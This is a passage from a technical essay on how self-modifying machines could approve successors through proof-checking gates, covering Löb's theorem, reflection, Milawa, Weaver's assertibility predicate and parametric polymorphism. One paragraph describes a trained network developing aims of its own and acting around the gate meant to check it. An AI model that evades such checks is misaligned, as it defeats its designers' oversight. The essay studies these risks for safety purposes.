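Another attempt to escape the obstacle starts from the observation that anyone who acts on proofs in T already assumes that T is sound. A chess program follows the rules of chess without containing a statement that these are the right rules. Similarly, A1 doesn't need an axiom about T, because in using T it already assumes that T gives true results about the world. A1 should then extend this assumption to proofs in T from any other source, including a successor.

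For proofs that A1 receives, this is correct, and it is another way of describing what the gate does.

It is much harder to see how the assumption would help before any proof has arrived. To decide whether to take action B, A1 has to look for a proof in T that B achieves G. An assumption that A1 merely takes for granted doesn't appear in any proof, so A1 finds no proof and doesn't build A0. The designers can change this only by putting the assumption somewhere in A1's program, and there are two obvious places.

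They can add it to the axioms, but this again allows only one more generation.

The designers can instead add it to the rule for acting. A1 would then no longer need a proof that B achieves G, just a proof that A0 acts only on valid proofs in T. This works, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem limits what T can prove, not which rules people may build into a machine. The designers, who believe that T is sound, have then made the decisive judgment for A1.

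So the observation about taking T for granted doesn't dissolve the obstacle by itself, but it does point to a practical design.

### Approving the gate instead of the outcome

In a simple version of the second option, a machine may build another only if it has a proof that the new machine has an exact copy of the gate, that all the new machine's actions go through this copy, and that the same rule binds it. For a well-chosen design, T can prove all of this because these are facts about the new machine's code and construction. No machine has to prove that its successor's theorems are true. The line of machines can continue to version 1,000,000, and anyone who believes that T is sound can conclude that every accepted action satisfied the specification.

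This conclusion is an inference from the definitions, and it holds only if the specification makes sense when several machines follow it. If each new machine started with its own budget of 100, the group could spend without limit. Instead, a parent with 100 left could transfer 40 to its successor and keep 60. The invariant would be that the machines' allowances never total more than 100, and the gate would check each transfer as it checks a payment.

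One drawback is that a machine that follows the rule can't show in T that doing so serves G. The designers therefore can't let the machine reconsider the rule. If they let it drop or revise the rule whenever it can prove that something else would serve G better, they bring back the question of whether following the rule serves G, which can't be settled in T.

Keeping the gate identical also keeps T the same, so no later machine can act on a proof that needs a stronger axiom. This would seldom matter for payments, but it might for changes whose safety depends on deeper mathematics.

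Some researchers prefer this kind of arrangement for reasons mostly unrelated to proof checking. They would rather study systems in which a fixed upper level supervises a powerful, changing lower level than systems that may rewrite every part of themselves. Full self-modification makes the theory much harder, and a system with a fixed level might still be capable enough for the most important tasks. Today's machine learning has a similar structure, in which a training procedure written by people produces a network that nobody fully understands.

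The main objection is that people who don't understand the lower level can't assume its effects will be confined to that level. Training could produce something inside the network that pursues its own aims, including changes to the system that its designers meant to forbid. Guarantees about what a training procedure produces if it runs forever don't help much, because real training runs for a limited time. For the gate, the objection applies to the claim that all actions go through it. Even if the checker rejects every bad proof, it won't protect anyone if the proposer finds a way to act without going through the gate.

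Others no longer want to prove a safety condition for every action. They would rather establish, with high probability, that a system as a whole has certain properties and that its successors will keep them. This approach would suit agents that weigh probabilities better than a rule permitting only proved actions would. But it gives up the gate's main advantage, which is that a small program can decide whether to allow each action without judging the proposer.

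A fixed gate also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they discover after the probe has left that the specification counts payments but not debts, they have to correct the copy on the probe and on every machine it has built. They could provide a way to send corrections, but whoever can send one can also weaken the gate, so that person and the channel become part of the trusted base.

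## Accepting whole classes of proofs without full trust

To approve a successor in advance, a parent has to know that whatever the successor's gate accepts will be safe. Write Safe(a) for the sentence that the gate requires about an action a. The parent then has to prove in T:

for every action a, if the gate accepts a, then Safe(a).

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving the sentence for a gate that accepts every valid proof in T. But T can sometimes prove it for a gate that accepts a smaller class of proofs, or for one that tests actions without using proofs.

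### Direct tests and weaker proof systems

The simplest gate that T can approve is a direct test, such as adding s and x and comparing the sum with 100. Once T has proved the test correct, nobody has to find or check proofs for individual payments.

The test can reject some safe actions. Suppose that programs must stop within a million steps. A gate could accept any program that has at most a million instructions and only jumps forward, like Necula and Lee's packet filters. Such a program carries out each instruction at most once, so T can easily prove that it meets the limit. The gate will reject every program with a loop, even if the loop runs only ten times. The designers no longer need a separate proof for each program, but they give up the safe programs that contain loops.

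Proofs are more flexible than a fixed test because the proposer can use a new argument for each program. The designers can keep some of this flexibility by accepting only proofs in a weaker system S that T proves sound. For example, T could be ZFC and S could be Peano arithmetic. The whole numbers form a set in ZFC, which makes it possible to define truth for arithmetical sentences. ZFC can then prove that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that the inference rules preserve truth. A parent that reasons in ZFC can therefore approve a gate that accepts any proof in Peano arithmetic, without knowing in advance which proofs the gate will receive.

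S can also be much closer to T. Harrison notes that Peano arithmetic and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) can each prove "if φ is provable, then φ" when the proofs may use only a fixed finite set of the system's own axioms. For ZF, the argument goes like this:

1. Choose N axioms of ZF, and suppose that they prove φ although φ is false.
2. The N axioms and "not φ" then form a single true statement about all sets.
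3. For each statement of this kind, ZF proves that if it is true, it also holds inside some set, when "every" and "some" refer only to members of that set.
4. Inside that set, the N axioms hold and φ fails. This is impossible, because anything proved from the N axioms holds wherever they hold.

Every proof in ZF uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to a fragment that ZF can prove sound. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because no finite set of ZF's axioms proves all of ZF's theorems. The designers have to choose the fragment before the successor leaves, and the gate will reject any proof that needs an axiom outside it.

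With a weaker system S, the proposer still has to supply a proof for each action. The parent can give its approval in advance, but it loses every action whose safety only the stronger system can prove. If S is Peano arithmetic, those actions include running the general Goodstein routine.

### Why a fixed gate loses strength only once

Keeping the gate fixed at S avoids the loss of strength at each step in the chain of weaker successors. The theorem that T proves about S doesn't depend on which program submits the proofs, so it applies to both version 2 and version 1,000,000 of the search program. If each accepted change keeps the system safe and leaves the gate in place, T can prove by induction that the system remains safe after any number of changes.

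Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* describes such a gate for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. The gate requires a proof that the new version is safe until it is itself replaced. It also compares the code directly to check that the new version either has the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, or has none. People verifying the system have to show only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of those proofs are true.

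The successor might instead build a separate machine, outside this gate, with its own checker for S. S is strong enough if the successor only has to prove that the new machine has an exact copy of the gate and obeys the same rule. T can also prove from the start that every machine in the line will act safely, which it couldn't do when the copied gates accepted proofs in T.

But if the successor has to prove that everything the new machine does will be safe, it has to prove that the system the new gate uses is sound. That system then has to be weaker than S, so each generation again loses proof strength.

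### Proofs up to a fixed length

The designers can also keep all the axioms of T and limit the length of the proofs. If the gate rejects every text longer than n symbols, the parent needs to prove:

for every action a, if T proves Safe(a) in at most n symbols, then Safe(a).

For any particular n, T can prove this. Checking every possible text would take far too long, but Pudlak found a much shorter proof of Con(n), the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. The length of Pudlak's proof grows no faster than a fixed power of n. As in Artemov's selector, T uses a limited definition of truth, which here covers sentences of at most n symbols. Every sentence in a proof of at most n symbols is itself at most that long, so T can show that the proof's last line is true, which gives the parent the sentence it needs.

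A parent can therefore approve a successor that reasons in the parent's own system, provided the successor acts only on proofs within the limit. Necula and Lee's checksum routine and its proof took up 1,610 bytes together, so a limit of a million symbols would leave plenty of room for similar safety claims. Suppose, for illustration, that the parent's approval needs 100n symbols for a limit of n symbols. For a limit of a million, the approval would be 100 million symbols long, which an ordinary computer can store and check. The parent writes it once, and it covers everything the successor will do under that limit.

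The parent has to choose n in advance. T can't prove Con(n) for all n at once, because that would prove T is consistent. The approval also can't be very much shorter than n, because it implies Con(n) and Pudlak's lower bound applies. The parent therefore can't use a limit of 10^100 symbols.

If the successor has to approve another independent machine this way, the proof for that approval must fit within the successor's own limit. Suppose approving a machine with a limit of n symbols takes a proof of 100n symbols, which is an invented figure. A machine with a limit of 10^12 symbols could then approve one with a limit of 10^10, which could approve one with a limit of 10^8, and the sixth machine could act only on proofs of at most 100 symbols. The limit doesn't fall if the same gate stays in place and only the system behind it changes.

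### Proving a procedure correct once

With a weaker system or a length limit, the gate still checks a separate proof for each action. It could avoid this work by using a fast procedure that someone has proved correct and accepting its answers without further proof. Designers of theorem provers call this reflection.

Harrison gives an example from a logic whose only connective is ≡, "if and only if". Stanisław Leśniewski showed in 1929 that a formula of this logic is provable exactly when every letter in it occurs an even number of times. In

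(p ≡ (q ≡ r)) ≡ (r ≡ (p ≡ q))

each letter occurs twice, so the formula is provable. An ordinary proof has to swap and regroup the parts one rule at a time, but a prover that uses Leśniewski's result only has to count letters.

In general, T proves once that if a procedure D accepts φ, then φ is provable. When D accepts a new sentence φ, the gate can conclude □φ and then infer φ using the rule that permits φ after a proof of □φ. This rule requires extra trust in T. When D handles only a limited kind of sentence, T can often define truth for that kind and prove directly that D accepts only true sentences. D is then a direct test, and the gate doesn't need the rule.

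Robert Boyer and J Moore took this direct route with their prover NQTHM in 1981. A user could add a program for simplifying formulas after proving that the simplified formula always has the same value as the original. Boyer and Moore used this to add a program that cancels terms in arithmetic equations, and one of them proved it correct in a day.

Reflection adds to the trusted base because the proof is about a mathematical function, while the prover runs compiled code. In NQTHM's original programming language, an integer that grew too large silently wrapped around to a different value. Boyer and Moore avoided this with an addition routine that failed instead. According to Harrison's 1995 survey, every existing reflection system relied on an informal step from the function to the code.

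Reflection also makes it hard to produce a detailed proof that another program can check. This seems a serious drawback for a gate that checks an untrusted successor's proofs, because the successor then needs to exploit a bug in only one program.

Binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of logical formulas that is useful in hardware design, were one difficult case for full proofs in Harrison's survey. Carrying out every step by primitive inference made the program about 40 times slower. Arithmetic with large numbers could slow down more, because the prover has to derive results that a processor can calculate directly. Search slows down much less, because a program may go through millions of formulas to find a contradiction but only has to write out the usually short path that led there.

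A 40-fold slowdown may be acceptable when the gate checks one new program a day, but it would be much harder to accept in a vehicle that must decide every half second.

### A checker that accepts larger steps

The prover Milawa uses reflection to replace its own proof checker. Jared Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, describes the first checker, Level 1, which accepts only the most primitive steps. It is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary mathematical review. Later checkers accept larger steps. Level 2 adds rules for propositional logic, Level 10 can rewrite formulas under stated conditions, and Level 11 accepts the prover's high-level proof methods.

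Before the user can switch to a new checker, the current one has to accept a proof of what Davis calls the fidelity claim:

whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a proof of φ that Level 1 accepts.

Every new checker has to be faithful to Level 1, not just to the checker before it. The current checker checks the proof of this claim.

Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody then has to generate the Level 1 proof of φ, because knowing that one exists is enough. The saving can be large because even simple results have bulky proofs. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* includes a small lemma that a list always contains more ordered pairs than any of its elements. Its proof object contains 4.7 million ordered pairs. But the developers first had to prove all the fidelity claims. According to Myreen (2019), the file with these proofs is 4 gigabytes and the running time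 is 16 hours.

Löb's theorem doesn't limit this sequence, because the fidelity claim is about which sentences have proofs, not which are true. The claim is trivial for Level 1 itself. The sequence can therefore continue through any number of checkers. It neither loses nor gains strength, because all the levels prove the same theorems.

For the same reason, fidelity doesn't let a parent approve its successor's results in advance. Even given that Level 11 accepts only what Level 1 could prove, the parent still needs the soundness of Level 1 to conclude that those results are true. A Milawa-style gate saves checking time but doesn't remove this obstacle to advance approval.

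The gate also has to rely on statements that proofs exist. The consistent system with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction" proves that every sentence has a proof, so it could prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts every text. After switching to that checker, the gate would accept 0 = 1. Milawa avoids this problem if one trusts the HOL4 proof of its soundness, which covers the switching mechanism and rules out a proof that true equals false.

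### New axioms with a certificate

A gate that starts with a weak system might later need a stronger one. Amin's *climber*, a small project written in Lean, shows how a gate could add axioms. The proposer submits an axiom schema (a pattern that yields infinitely many axioms) and a certificate (a Lean proof that every instance of the schema is true). If Lean's kernel accepts the certificate, the schema joins the system.

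The starting system, T₀, has a few rules for "if … then" and for falsehood. It can't derive Peirce's law,

((p → q) → p) → p,

although this is true whichever of p and q are true or false. To show that T₀ can't derive it, Amin uses three values, 0, ½ and 1. The value of x → y is 1 if x is at most y, and otherwise it is the value of y. Every theorem of T₀ then has the value 1, whatever values its letters have. But if p is ½ and q is 0:

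- p → q has the value 0.
- (p → q) → p has the value 1.
- Peirce's law has the value ½.

The certificate for Peirce's law handles the cases where p is true and where p is false separately, so it uses the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", which Lean supplies. Once the gate has admitted the schema, the enlarged system can derive Peirce's law.

A more relevant example adds the soundness schema for T₀, "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", which lets the enlarged system prove that T₀ is consistent. The certificate is a Lean proof that all theorems of T₀ are true.

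The result is less striking than it may sound, because T₀ fails to derive its own consistency for a much simpler reason than Gödel's theorem. T₀ has no rules about provability, so "T₀ proves φ" is an unexplained statement within it. Amin describes the project as a one-step, propositional skeleton of a longer sequence, in which each stage would need its own notion of provability.

A version with a language model as the proposer runs three rounds by default. If a certificate fails, the model receives Lean's error message and may try once more. The admitted schemas are typically familiar laws of classical logic, such as "if not-φ leads to a contradiction, then φ".

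Certificates are necessary because adding a statement of trust can make a consistent system inconsistent. Harrison points out that this happens to Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Adding the statement that this enlarged system is consistent implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, contradicting that axiom.

In both of Amin's examples, the certificate's assumptions come from Lean's logic, which provides excluded middle, the definition of truth for the smaller system, and the induction over proofs that establishes soundness. The gate can therefore recover strength only through additions that Lean can certify, and if Lean is consistent, it can't certify its own soundness.

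The same limit affects approval in advance. Amin proves in Lean that if every added schema is sound, the resulting system proves only truths. The theorem covers certificates that already exist, so a parent that knows only that Lean's kernel will accept some future certificate must still assume that what Lean proves is true. *climber* can therefore extend a gate step by step, with Lean as a fixed upper limit.

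### Acting on what is assertible

The method that Weaver uses for trusting an assistant's theorems keeps truth and permission apart. Weaver adds a predicate, which we can write Assert(φ), for "φ is assertible". Informally, this means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. The main principles are:

- If φ, then Assert(φ).
- If A → B and A are both assertible, then B is assertible.
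- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is assertible, and similar principles hold for "and" and "for every n".
- Every axiom of the enlarged system is assertible.

By going through a proof line by line, the system can show that every line is assertible. It therefore proves a single sentence that covers all its own theorems:

for every φ, if φ is provable, then Assert(φ).

This, together with the rule that Assert(A) permits whatever A permits, handles two cases in which permission to act on □A was not enough. If M proves "A or □A", it can conclude Assert(A), because Assert(A) follows in either case. If M proves "for every n, □A(n)", it can conclude that every A(n) is assertible, and then that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

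Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because M can't infer φ from Assert(φ). That step would make the system inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, the first principle makes L assertible, which contradicts L. The system therefore proves "not L", which means that L is assertible. If it could also prove "if L is assertible, then L", it would prove both L and "not L".

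The system also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain Assert. Otherwise, it would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence would then be assertible, and M would have permission to do anything.

M can prove that its system's consistency is assertible, but not that the system is consistent. Whether it is safe to act on such results depends on the original system. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency is again not enough, because a consistent system can contain the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the enlarged system then proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. People therefore have to judge from outside the original system that it is sound, and they build this judgment into M's rule for acting.

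This works for an assistant that only proves theorems. For successors that act, Weaver repeats the predicate. A machine may act if it proves that the action makes the goal G assertible a certain number of times over, as in Assert(Assert(G)). The first machine needs κ₁ layers, the second needs κ₂, and so on, with each number one larger than the next:

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, …

Both machines reason in the same system. When the second machine has proved that its action leads to κ₂ layers, the first can conclude that this is assertible. That adds a layer, which gives the first machine exactly the κ₁ layers it needs to switch the second machine on.

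For ten machines, the numbers could be 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Whole numbers can't keep falling by one forever, so for an endless line Weaver leaves the κ's as symbols without definite values. The equations can't introduce a contradiction, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many equations, and ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver acknowledges that the solution is nonstandard and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. But nobody can then say how far a machine's permission to act is from the claim that G will come about.

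### Counting the replacements still to come

The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also uses an unspecified number, in a method called parametric polymorphism. Its system contains a symbol κ for a whole number, and for every formula φ(κ) it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

People can see by induction that the axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, everything the system proves is true for n, which makes the axioms true for n + 1. The system can't use this argument to prove its own consistency. It proves only "if κ > 0, then this system is consistent", and it can't prove that κ > 0.

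Let Safe(κ, v) mean that version v of a program and its successors behave safely through the next κ replacements. Version 1 installs version 2 only if it has a proof of Safe(κ, version 2). If κ > 0, version 1 can conclude in advance that Safe(κ − 1, version 2) holds for any version 2 it might install. Installing version 2 is itself one of the κ replacements, so this is enough to establish Safe(κ, version 1). If κ is 0, there are no replacements to cover. Version 2 can use the same system and argument for version 3.

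As Weaver notes, no agent in the resulting sequence falls below a strength fixed at the start. But the specification has to take the form "nothing goes wrong within a certain number of replacements". This works for a rule such as "never overwrite this file", but not for "press this button eventually". The designers also have to carry out the induction over κ themselves, since the system can't.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in the prover HOL4. They work with a description of higher-order logic inside HOL4, which they call inner HOL. To get from "inner HOL proves φ" to φ, they use the following argument:

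1. Assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that one can't reach from smaller sets by taking all their subsets or by combining fewer sets than that size. A collection this large can serve as a universe of sets in which the formulas of inner HOL have a meaning.
2. By an earlier soundness theorem, everything that inner HOL proves is true in this universe.
3. A program translates φ into inner HOL and proves in HOL4 that the translation has the same truth value as φ.
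4. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true.

The program can produce this result for almost any φ, including a false one. It has about 1,800 lines of code and relies on another 1,000 lines of proofs.

The proof in inner HOL can't itself assume the cardinal used in the first step. To trust proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals, HOL4 needs n + 1. This would normally mean a weaker successor in every generation, but Fallenstein and Kumar match the falling number of cardinals to the falling number of replacements. Before installing version v, the system requires a proof of this statement:

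for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Suppose the first version wants a guarantee for three replacements and assumes three nested cardinals. It uses one to justify its trust in the next version's proof, which leaves two cardinals for the two remaining replacements. Because the required statement is about every t, each version can demand the same kind of proof from its successor.

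This method lets a new version change the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unlike the fixed gate for an operating system. It requires assuming at the start that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the existence of a Mahlo cardinal is more than enough. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Set theorists often study the assumption that one exists, but ZFC can't prove it if ZFC is consistent.

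I worry less about that assumption than about a mistake in the definition of Safe. Still, accepting it makes sense only if the successor needs to change its replacement mechanism. If the mechanism can stay the same, a parent that reasons in ZFC can approve a gate for proofs in Peano arithmetic without assuming any large cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar left applying their method to a working self-modifying system for later work.
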